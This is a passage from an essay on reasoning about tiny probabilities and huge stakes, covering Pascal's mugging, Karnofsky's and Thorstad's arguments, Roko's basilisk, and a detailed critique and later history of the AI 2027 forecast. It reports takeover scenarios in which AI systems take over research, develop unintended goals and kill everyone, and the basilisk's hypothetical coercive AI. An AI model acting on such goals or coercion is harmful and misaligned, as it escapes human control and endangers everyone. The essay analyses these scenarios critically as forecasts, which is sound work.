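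Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to do this, but concedes that the threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million, and the Marquis de Condorcet something nearer 1 in 100,000. But people can divide a risk into pieces small enough to ignore. By one rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who applied Condorcet's threshold to each crossing would never look, and crossing once a day for 50 years would give them about a 14 percent chance of injury.

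### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a different solution. If the fate of n people depends on one person, at most about one person in n can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, you should assign a probability of roughly 1/n to being able to affect n others. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

The penalty removes the size of the threat from the calculation. Without evidence, the mugger's offer has an expected value of n × 1/n, or one life. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L makes it worth about L lives, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Saving one expected life for five dollars would still be a bargain, and the sum of expected values over ever larger populations would still not converge. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to combine the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity.

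A penalty this steep can make a person unable to learn. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a person refuses the mugger's offer, and the mugger responds by tearing open the sky and appearing in the gap. The person agrees that this is remarkable but still doesn't believe the offer. With a prior of one in a googolplex, no evidence could be convincing, because a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ and Yudkowsky estimated that a century of sensory experience could never supply a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶. A few days later, a colleague shows the person some simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and people alive today could affect all those lives by surviving or not. The person therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

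The problem has a partial solution. If the sky is a billion times more likely to open when the mugger is honest than when the mugger is lying, seeing it open raises the expected value of the offer to a billion lives, and the person should pay. But they would still be almost certain that paying would do no good, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. He said that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and think again. He admitted that this breaks the strict rules of Bayesian updating, but thought it reasonable for a mind that can't work out everything its beliefs imply. He called the problem "wide-open".

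None of this applies to existential risk at its usual scale. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 10¹¹ or so humans who have ever lived decide whether that life will exist. The leverage penalty then gives a prior of about 1 in 10⁶⁸ of being one of those humans. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and people get far more than that by seeing that they are on Earth.

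### When high stakes are not a mugging

Yudkowsky has complained that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charity appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. In his view, Pascal's wager is a fallacy because of its low probability, which large stakes don't imply. He thinks people who work on existential risk should argue that the chance of an enormous benefit is substantial, rather than argue from a tiny one. One reason he gave is that if some projects have a reasonable chance of helping, they will beat the ones with a minute chance anyway. The other is that saying the probability doesn't matter, so long as it isn't zero, lets someone avoid answering objections.

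He applied the rule to his own side, saying that he wouldn't take up a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, though he might avoid a danger that unlikely. When critics called a talk about AI research Pascalian, he pointed out that its speaker had multiplied four probabilities and got about 7 percent, which is the kind of chance people take when they start a company. One critic replied that the fourth probability was a 30 percent chance that current work would make the difference, and that few donors could be so confident about one organisation. This is a better objection than calling the talk Pascalian, because people can discuss a specific number.

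Even much smaller probabilities can justify action. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, but nobody thinks pilots are foolish to practise for engine failure. The same reasoning can justify small contributions to a large effort. One vote or one donation to medical research will almost certainly change nothing, but the election or the research as a whole may matter a great deal.

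Where the probability comes from also matters. Geologists can estimate from the record of impacts that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, or in one century out of a million. That probability is low but well supported. There is no such record for the mugger's claim, so the probability assigned to it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

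In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet in exchange for a promised quintillion days of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this reward was too small to create the real puzzle, because he would readily put the chance that the offer was honest below one in a quintillion. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger only wants a pint of beer and doesn't claim any magic powers. He relies on plausible claims about how many people may live in the future and on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect them. One answer is that if Pascal spent the money on something else, that would also have some chance of helping future people, and probably a better one.

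### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people were making a more ordinary statistical mistake. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected to ranking charities by rough estimates without asking how reliable each estimate was. For example, if you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, taking the guess literally would mean funding the research instead of saving the child.

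Review sites deal with a version of this problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 each, to every beer. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 4.0 and the second 4.7.

For charities, Karnofsky used a model worked out by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of s₀². Someone estimates that one action has a value of X, and the variance of the estimate's error is s². The best guess is then:

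adjusted value = X · s₀²/(s₀² + s²)

The result stays close to X when the estimate is precise, because s² is small, and falls towards zero when the estimate is very rough. Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's claim is about as large as the claim itself. With s₀ = 1 and s = X, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1), so bigger claims deserve less weight.

| Estimate | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals the estimate |
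| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, where the error doesn't grow, a larger estimate still ranks higher, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. It also depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible from the start.

Steven Kaas criticised Karnofsky's bell-curve prior in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI, whose work Karnofsky had criticised, paid for the reply. Kaas noted that under this prior, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less probable than an average one. Such priors have already failed on a real case. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities do in rich ones, but a bell curve gives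 even a result seven standard deviations above the average a probability of one in hundreds of billions.

Shulman also showed that the prior has an absurd consequence. If humanity has a good chance of a long future, then some past work, such as tracking asteroids, was immensely valuable. Because the prior rules out work that valuable, it implies that humanity is doomed and that we can learn this by studying charities.

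Kaas then tried a prior with a longer tail, in which 1 in 1,000 charities saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. To match a proven member of the first group, a charity would need only a 1 percent chance of belonging to the second. Raising the probability from one in a million to 1 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, or 13 bits of evidence. Kaas thought this was achievable, since people who run into a friend abroad overcome odds of billions to one as soon as they recognise the face. But nobody has practised recognising charities that prevent extinction the way people have practised recognising faces, by doing it many times and finding out whether they were right.

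Kaas's asteroid example is more persuasive. A survey costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Counting only people now alive, and assuming the usual probability of an impact, that works out at roughly $10,000 per life saved, against $1,000 for good international aid. The survey is as cost-effective as aid if humanity's whole future is worth about ten times as much as the lives of everyone alive today. Many people would accept that, and no step relies on a made-up probability.

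Karnofsky replied that he had always agreed with Kaas's title. His adjustment was meant to rule out charities whose only strong argument is that the stakes are enormous. But he thought his critics neglected the indirect effects of ordinary good deeds, which might also improve the distant future. Kaas had estimated one such effect, faster economic growth leading to earlier space settlement, and found it tiny. A year's delay would lose about as much value as a one in several billion chance of extinction. But growth could also make humanity safer or less safe, and Kaas had no estimate for that.

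### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact falls faster than its size grows. He suspected that if it does, his conclusions hold for any reasonable prior. Kaas answered that good evidence could still overcome such a prior. Both positions require an estimate of how probable the enormous impact is, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who prioritize the distant future often pick a number without arguing for it. He calls their method the nontrivial probability gambit. When a critic says a claim is implausible and poorly supported, they reply that it deserves at least, say, a 1 percent chance, and that 1 percent of an astronomical number is still astronomical.

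His main example is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now but will soon fall and stay low. If true, it makes reducing risk now far more valuable. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises the average to five. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 1 percent in every century. But if the risk is 20 percent this century and one in a million in each later one, removing this century's risk gains about 200,000 centuries.

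If the time of perils has a credence of 1 percent and constant risk has the other 99, the expected gain is still about 2,000 centuries. The philosopher Richard Chappell had made this point against an earlier paper by Thorstad, which concluded that the time of perils was "probably false". Showing that the hypothesis is probably false isn't enough, because on these numbers it accounts for most of the expected gain unless its credence drops below about 1 in 200,000.

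Thorstad answers that the credence may well be that low. The strong form of the hypothesis combines several claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He compares it with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Most of the countless detailed stories about the future must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true, so someone who assigns one of them 1 percent needs an argument for it. He adds that the gambit becomes less effective when people repeat it. Five separate claims at 1 percent each multiply to one in ten billion, which would reduce the 200,000 centuries to about 18 hours.

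Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1 percent as an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis credible. He thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils. He also denied that people who find a claim plausible have a special duty to prove it. He argued that neither side can treat its own priors as the default, and that anyone who wants to change the other side's mind has to offer a reason.

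In 2022, before Thorstad named the gambit, Shulman argued that settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth, that AI systems with the right goals could block ones with the wrong goals, and that advanced technology could enforce treaties for billions of years, according to EA Forum's *Time of perils*. He also expected cheap local manufacturing to help economies recover. These are claims about mechanisms, which is what Thorstad asked for. They also share a cause, because if technology makes civilisation stable at all, it could both lower the risk and keep it low. Multiplying Thorstad's four claims as if they were independent would therefore give too low a probability. Still, nobody has observed any of these mechanisms working, and some could make things worse, since a system that can enforce treaties for that long could also enforce a tyranny.

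Chappell seems right about the logic, and Thorstad seems right about what is missing. Anyone who asks for money or sacrifice should support the probability that the request depends on. But a critic who puts that probability below 1 in 200,000 also makes a confident claim, and the chance that the critic's reasoning contains a mistake may be much higher than 1 in 200,000.

### Arguments that one can't refute

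People often disbelieve an argument's conclusion but can't find the flaw in the argument. Peter Hurford discussed the practical side of this problem in *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* (2013). When a cause has no record of measured results, donors have to rely on someone's ability to predict what will work. Hurford thought people were bad at this even for ordinary social programmes, many of which sounded sensible but did little. He preferred to support work with demonstrated results, or research into whether the unproven causes deserved support.

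This policy would rule out all work on extinction if applied strictly, since nobody can run a trial in which some worlds end. It works better if it requires only partial results. Astronomers, for example, have never stopped an asteroid from killing everyone, but they can count the large asteroids they have found.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander described reading a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around close encounters with Venus. The book convinced him. He then read a rebuttal that convinced him the book was obviously wrong, and a reply from Velikovsky that convinced him it was right after all. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and that he should trust the professors even when he couldn't refute a crank.

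Remaining unconvinced by an argument you can't refute can be sound Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that 90 percent of true theories in some field, and 80 percent of false ones, come with an argument that you can't refute. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so such an argument should raise a credence of 1 percent to only about 1.1 percent. For an expert who is fooled by only 10 percent of false theories, the ratio is 9, and the same argument raises the credence to about 8 percent. How far to trust an argument therefore depends partly on how good you are at catching bad ones in that field. Alexander didn't want everyone to give up on arguments, because then nobody would correct the experts.

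Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, follow a looser rule. They suspect a mistake when a conclusion is both speculative and "fanatical", which means it recommends putting everything into one cause even though success is unlikely. They will follow an argument from malaria nets to engineered pandemics, but most stop before it reaches the welfare of infinitely many aliens. Ajeya Cotra calls this journey the train to Crazy Town. The rule doesn't help people find the mistake, and they can use it to reject whatever makes them uncomfortable. But the methods that lead to these conclusions have mostly been checked on ordinary problems, so an extreme result is some evidence of a mistake.

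A related view is that a long chain of hypotheticals should never justify a decision now. Each added step makes the chain less probable, and an error near the end can turn a helpful action into a harmful one. This rule can mislead, because anyone can make an argument look long by cutting it into small steps, as the dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy showed. The rule is most useful when the later steps have no support except the earlier ones. Even then, the chain can be a good reason to investigate.

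### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that combined all these difficulties. He imagined a powerful future AI that wants to help humanity. The sooner it exists, the more people it can save, so it would want people to have worked harder to create it. It might therefore punish those who had known this and hadn't given all they could, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. People who foresaw the punishment would help in order to escape it. The threat could work only on someone who had thought of it, so reading the argument would supposedly be dangerous. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

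A punishment can't change the past, so the argument depends on an unusual decision theory. Yudkowsky had been developing one in which agents can influence each other without contact if each can predict how the other reasons. For example, two copies of one program could cooperate because each can predict that the other will do the same. Roko supposed that a person today and an AI decades in the future could influence each other in this way.

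Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for about five years. He later said he had never thought the argument was correct. He believed that a related idea might be dangerous, and that people who think they have found a harmful idea shouldn't publish it. Some readers had also found the post distressing. But the ban made the basilisk famous, because outsiders took it as proof that members believed the argument.

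Most members reject the argument, for several reasons:

- Once the AI exists, torturing anyone costs resources and gains it nothing. It would have a reason to follow through only if people's earlier choices had really depended on an accurate prediction of what it would do.
- People can't predict a superintelligent AI in anything like the detail that this requires. They can imagine a threat, but an imagined threat is not a deal with the AI.
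- A person who firmly refuses to give in to blackmail gives a blackmailer no reason to threaten them.
- Other possible AIs might punish people for helping to build the first one, or for giving in to threats. Nothing in the argument picks out Roko's AI from the rest, just as Pascal's wager doesn't show which god to believe in.

The last reply is weaker on its own than it looks, because Yudkowsky's objection to cancelling out the mugger's threats applies here too. The opposing threats needn't balance exactly, so someone who multiplies tiny probabilities by unlimited torture could still find that one outweighs the others. The objections to the mechanism are stronger, since they give reasons to think that Roko's AI would have no motive to punish anyone. For five years, though, worried readers couldn't find an open discussion of those objections on LessWrong.

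## Building a numerical forecast and answering its critics: the case of AI 2027

Roko's argument got little open criticism on LessWrong for years, but the community's best-known forecast has had plenty. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes the next few years month by month through a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. They kill everyone in one of the two endings. The team also published supporting research and the code for a model of when AI would automate programming, and planned to award prizes for the best rival scenarios. Critics found serious faults in the model. The team has since rebuilt it, graded its own predictions, and moved its dates later and then earlier again, most recently in November 2026.

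### A story set in the most likely year

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that anyone who missed the date on it could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, whose members include Eli Lifland, a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments). Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's first scenario held up, but most of those about politics and culture didn't. His record is therefore a better reason to trust AI 2027 on what AI will be able to do than on how governments will respond.

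The team set the story in 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AI to match people at most mental work. That year wasn't their median, the date by which they gave this a 50 percent chance. The two can be years apart. If someone gives 5 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other half over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Alexander told readers at launch to think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would move at least that quickly. The front page called the story the team's "best guess", and the team didn't add a note there about the difference between the most likely year and the median until November 2025.

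### How the model works

The model is a timeline, a forecast of when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The forecast relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long programming and research tasks take people, then works out an AI's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

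The simpler of the team's two methods goes like this:

1. Start in early 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
3. Choose a growth curve. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the two main forecasters, gave each curve a probability of roughly 40 percent.
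4. Find when the horizon reaches the length that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.
5. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total, because AI tools will speed up research along the way.

A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from a range for most of the inputs, which produces a spread of dates.

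The team described the superexponential curve only in words. The equation comes from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the work of a computational physicist who writes under that name. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling gets shorter. Then n doublings take a time of

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

Solving this for n, and doubling the starting horizon that many times, gives the horizon at time t:

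H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With the team's figures, the horizon H after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). It becomes infinite at 45 months, when the bracket reaches zero.

| Months after the start | Horizon on the exponential curve | Horizon on the superexponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
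| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. The exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, before the adjustments in the last two steps. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, so the dates differ by only eight months even though the thresholds differ 80-fold.

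### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal objected first to that curve, which reaches infinity after T₀/α months whatever the starting horizon. If AI systems in 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the superexponential curve would still reach Jurkovic's threshold in just under 45 months, while the exponential curve would take 17 years. A Reddit user had tried this in the team's own code, and the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. As titotal acknowledged, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but then there should be some evidence for choosing it.

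titotal found little in the four reasons the team gave. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, with a delay of about seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about one month for a recent model. But if the older model was ready six months earlier than its release date suggests, progress since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to drop this argument. Another was that METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, against 7 months since 2019. That was based on few data points, and it could equally be a one-time boost or a move to a faster exponential. The team also mentioned that superhuman AI might have an infinite time horizon, but doubted this themselves.

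The most substantial reason was that longer tasks need fewer new skills. The team guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each jump is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess matches the 10 percent figure. titotal doubted the guess because a year-long programming project needs experience, whereas an amateur can often get through a week's work by following tutorials, and because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

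The model also used fixed values for some very uncertain inputs. Every run had a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a shortening of 10 percent. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months with a shortening of 5 percent, or after 30 months with a shortening of 15 percent.

titotal also criticized the model's fit to past data. The team assumed that AI tools were already making research about 1.1 times as fast, and that this factor would keep growing. titotal ran the same equation backwards and found that it made progress 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. To match both the present and the past, the model would have needed a speedup of only 1.17 times by the arrival of the superhuman coder. Once the speedups were included, even the "exponential" curve bent upwards, and the typical superexponential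 curve didn't match METR's past measurements at all.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, then added estimates for several further obstacles. But titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range given by the fit. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

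Finally, a graph that the team had shared widely didn't come from the model. Its caption gave a shortening of 15 percent instead of 10. The original version left out METR's two earliest data points and put the latest at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander had called a version of the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo had cited one when he said that a new AI model was consistent with the forecast, though he added that it was too early to tell. When titotal kept asking, Lifland plotted real runs of the forecasting model beside the graph and agreed that the graph wasn't representative.

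To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each defensible given some plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. METR had only 11 data points, and the full model had at least nine adjustable parameters.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised to correct the write-up, but he didn't accept the main conclusion. He thought superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, and put the chance above 10 percent even if the superexponential curve was wrong. He also defended using judgement to adjust a calculation. When titotal fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores without assuming an upper limit, it levelled off at about 0.5. Lifland saw no sense in giving weight to that limit, because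 human solutions already scored 1.0.

They disagreed most about whether such a model should be published at all. titotal didn't mind rough models as an exercise, but objected to attaching one to a short story, presenting it as rigorous research and promoting it on podcasts, after which people made life decisions based on it. Lifland called the model the "least bad" available and challenged others to do better. Publishing it let people see where his dates came from and gave critics something definite to correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, held a similar view. He praised the critique but thought that few forecasts would survive such close scrutiny, and that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

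In 2013, Alexander defended made-up statistics on the grounds that rough numbers and some arithmetic can expose mistakes that intuition misses. That happened with this model, because nobody could have found the conflict between Jurkovic's two estimates of past speedups if the team hadn't written down an equation.

But a LessWrong member replied that being the least bad forecast is a poor defence. The member said that extending a measured trend gives a very different kind of evidence from having experienced forecasters choose a curve that suits their intuitions. Another member thought readers should treat the model as a check that the story didn't break with existing trends. The first answered that with so many adjustable numbers, someone could find a trend to fit almost any story. This is a strong objection, because a check that almost any story could pass provides little evidence. Lifland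 admitted that he had probably tuned the inputs towards his existing beliefs to some extent, though he said the modelling had also changed his mind and Kokotajlo's.

The team was right to publish, since its critics couldn't have corrected a private model. It should also have marked each input as measured or guessed, where casual readers would see it. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared outsiders would dismiss the forecast altogether, and he conceded that this might be motivated reasoning.

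### Rebuilding and grading

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected smaller research speedups before that point. Lifland had said in June that he hadn't had time to look closely at titotal's criticism of those speedups, and that they seemed reasonable to him. His own forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. He had said 2030, while its median was December 2028.

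In February 2026, the team then graded the story's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65 percent of the forecast pace.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
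| Leading company's value rises from $300 billion to $500 billion | by June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | the April 2025 model's path | 1.04 times the pace |
| The same horizon, against the erroneous graph | the graph's path | 0.66 times the pace |

The last two rows show why titotal was right to object to the graph. On the same measurements, AI progress was on schedule compared with the model but a third too slow compared with the graph, which is what most people had seen. The 1.04 is also weaker support for the model than it looks, because the two growth curves barely differ in their first year.

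The forecast did badly on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work. One critic noted that, by the team's own estimate, uplift in AI research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The critic added that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Part of the gap in uplift came from a lower estimate of the starting uplift. The total also depended on how the team combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gave 75 percent, but 7 of them were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead.

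Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. One exception was the gap between the leading American companies, which was at most two months, while the story had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make, and the team admitted that one passage was already true when they wrote it.

The team turns a grade into a new forecast by stretching the timeline for the rest of the story to match. In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed. Early results are a weak test of this assumption because the story departs furthest from familiar trends in its later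 part.

### Moving the dates back again

The forecast dates soon began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

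*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simpler method that the team had found by August. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' productivity, and the team assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift were really 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the same calculation would give the spring of 2029. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

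This method has far fewer adjustable numbers than the 2025 model, and a reader can redo it on paper. The team combined it with two other methods and then adjusted the result by judgement. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance to a date after October 2070.

The August update also put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. This grade is higher than February's, but it doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the team had dropped some expired predictions from the calculation, including the badly missed predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping them may be reasonable, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

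In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would do better relying on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

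Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The team responded in part by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But the surprise was also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the speedup a 40 percent chance, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 in the rival's favour, enough to raise credence in the rival from 20 percent to over 70. Filtering the old model's runs can't make this correction, because the remaining runs still follow the old model's account of what happens next. The team also looked for what had gone wrong, without reaching firm conclusions, and compared the result with simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

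METR's estimate could also be wrong, or AI might not be the main cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubted the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work, which were as high as 12-fold in informal polls. He calculated that even with a sevenfold speedup, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli converted into a speedup of about 1.3-fold. But the question compared the newest AI with an older model, so it probably understates the benefit over having no AI.

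Tadepalli's other main point is that even if AI soon automates AI research, it might not quickly surpass experts in fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's report doesn't bear on that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He suspected that many people were only then making changes they should have made months earlier.

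### Copying the procedure

A forecaster can copy most of what Kokotajlo's team did: publish the assumptions and code, invite criticism, grade the results in public, and revise the dates both earlier and later. The revisions don't show that the forecasts are accurate, but a team that always moved its dates the same way would seem to be ignoring evidence it could have anticipated.

The team's mistakes suggest some further precautions. Hundreds of people commented on AI 2027 before its release, though some saw only parts, yet an outsider was the one who noticed that the code didn't use the RE-Bench fit. At least one reviewer should therefore read the code, run the model backwards and try absurd inputs. The forecaster should fix the list of predictions and the method of averaging before any results come in. Keeping the same milestone also helps. The team has moved from the superhuman coder to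 the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Each change had a reason, but readers can't subtract one date from another to see how far the forecast has shifted.

### When the story is more convincing than the numbers

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and presumably few of them read the code. The story gives an exact course of events even where the team had little confidence in it. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story, and that any specific guess about such goals would be unlikely to be right. If there is a 20 percent chance that events move as fast as in the story, and an independent 15 percent chance that the systems develop those goals, the chance of both is 3 percent. Other goals could lead to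 the same ending, so a takeover may be much more probable than this particular story, but the conjunction fallacy makes it hard for readers to distinguish the two.

Writers may also come to find their own scenarios too plausible. The Christmas shoppers became more optimistic after picturing their plans, and Kokotajlo's team wrote their story through to the end, scrapped it and wrote it again. *Dark Speculation*, a proposal from November 2025, would have one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and then have insurance underwriters estimate how probable and how costly each one was. The writers could be as imaginative as they liked because they wouldn't have to defend a probability, and the underwriters would have no stake in the scenarios they assessed.

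AI 2027 provides a small test of this idea. FutureSearch, a separate group of forecasters, put its own estimates into the same timelines model and got a median of 2032, while Lifland and Jurkovic got 2027 or 2028. The median moved by four or five years depending on who chose the numbers, though this doesn't show who was right. Separating the jobs wouldn't have caught the faults in the growth curve, since FutureSearch used the same model. Underwriters would also have no record of past AI takeovers to work from.

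## Testing a disagreement with cruxes, bets and forecasting tournaments

FutureSearch and Kokotajlo's team put different numbers into the same model and got different dates, and the model couldn't show whose numbers were better. People who disagree like this can look for the belief that divides them, bet on it, or enter a tournament that scores their forecasts. LessWrong members and professional forecasters have tried all three on AI risk. They learned a good deal about where the two sides disagree, but hardly anyone changed their mind, and the scores so far don't support either side's view of extinction over the other's.

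### Double crux

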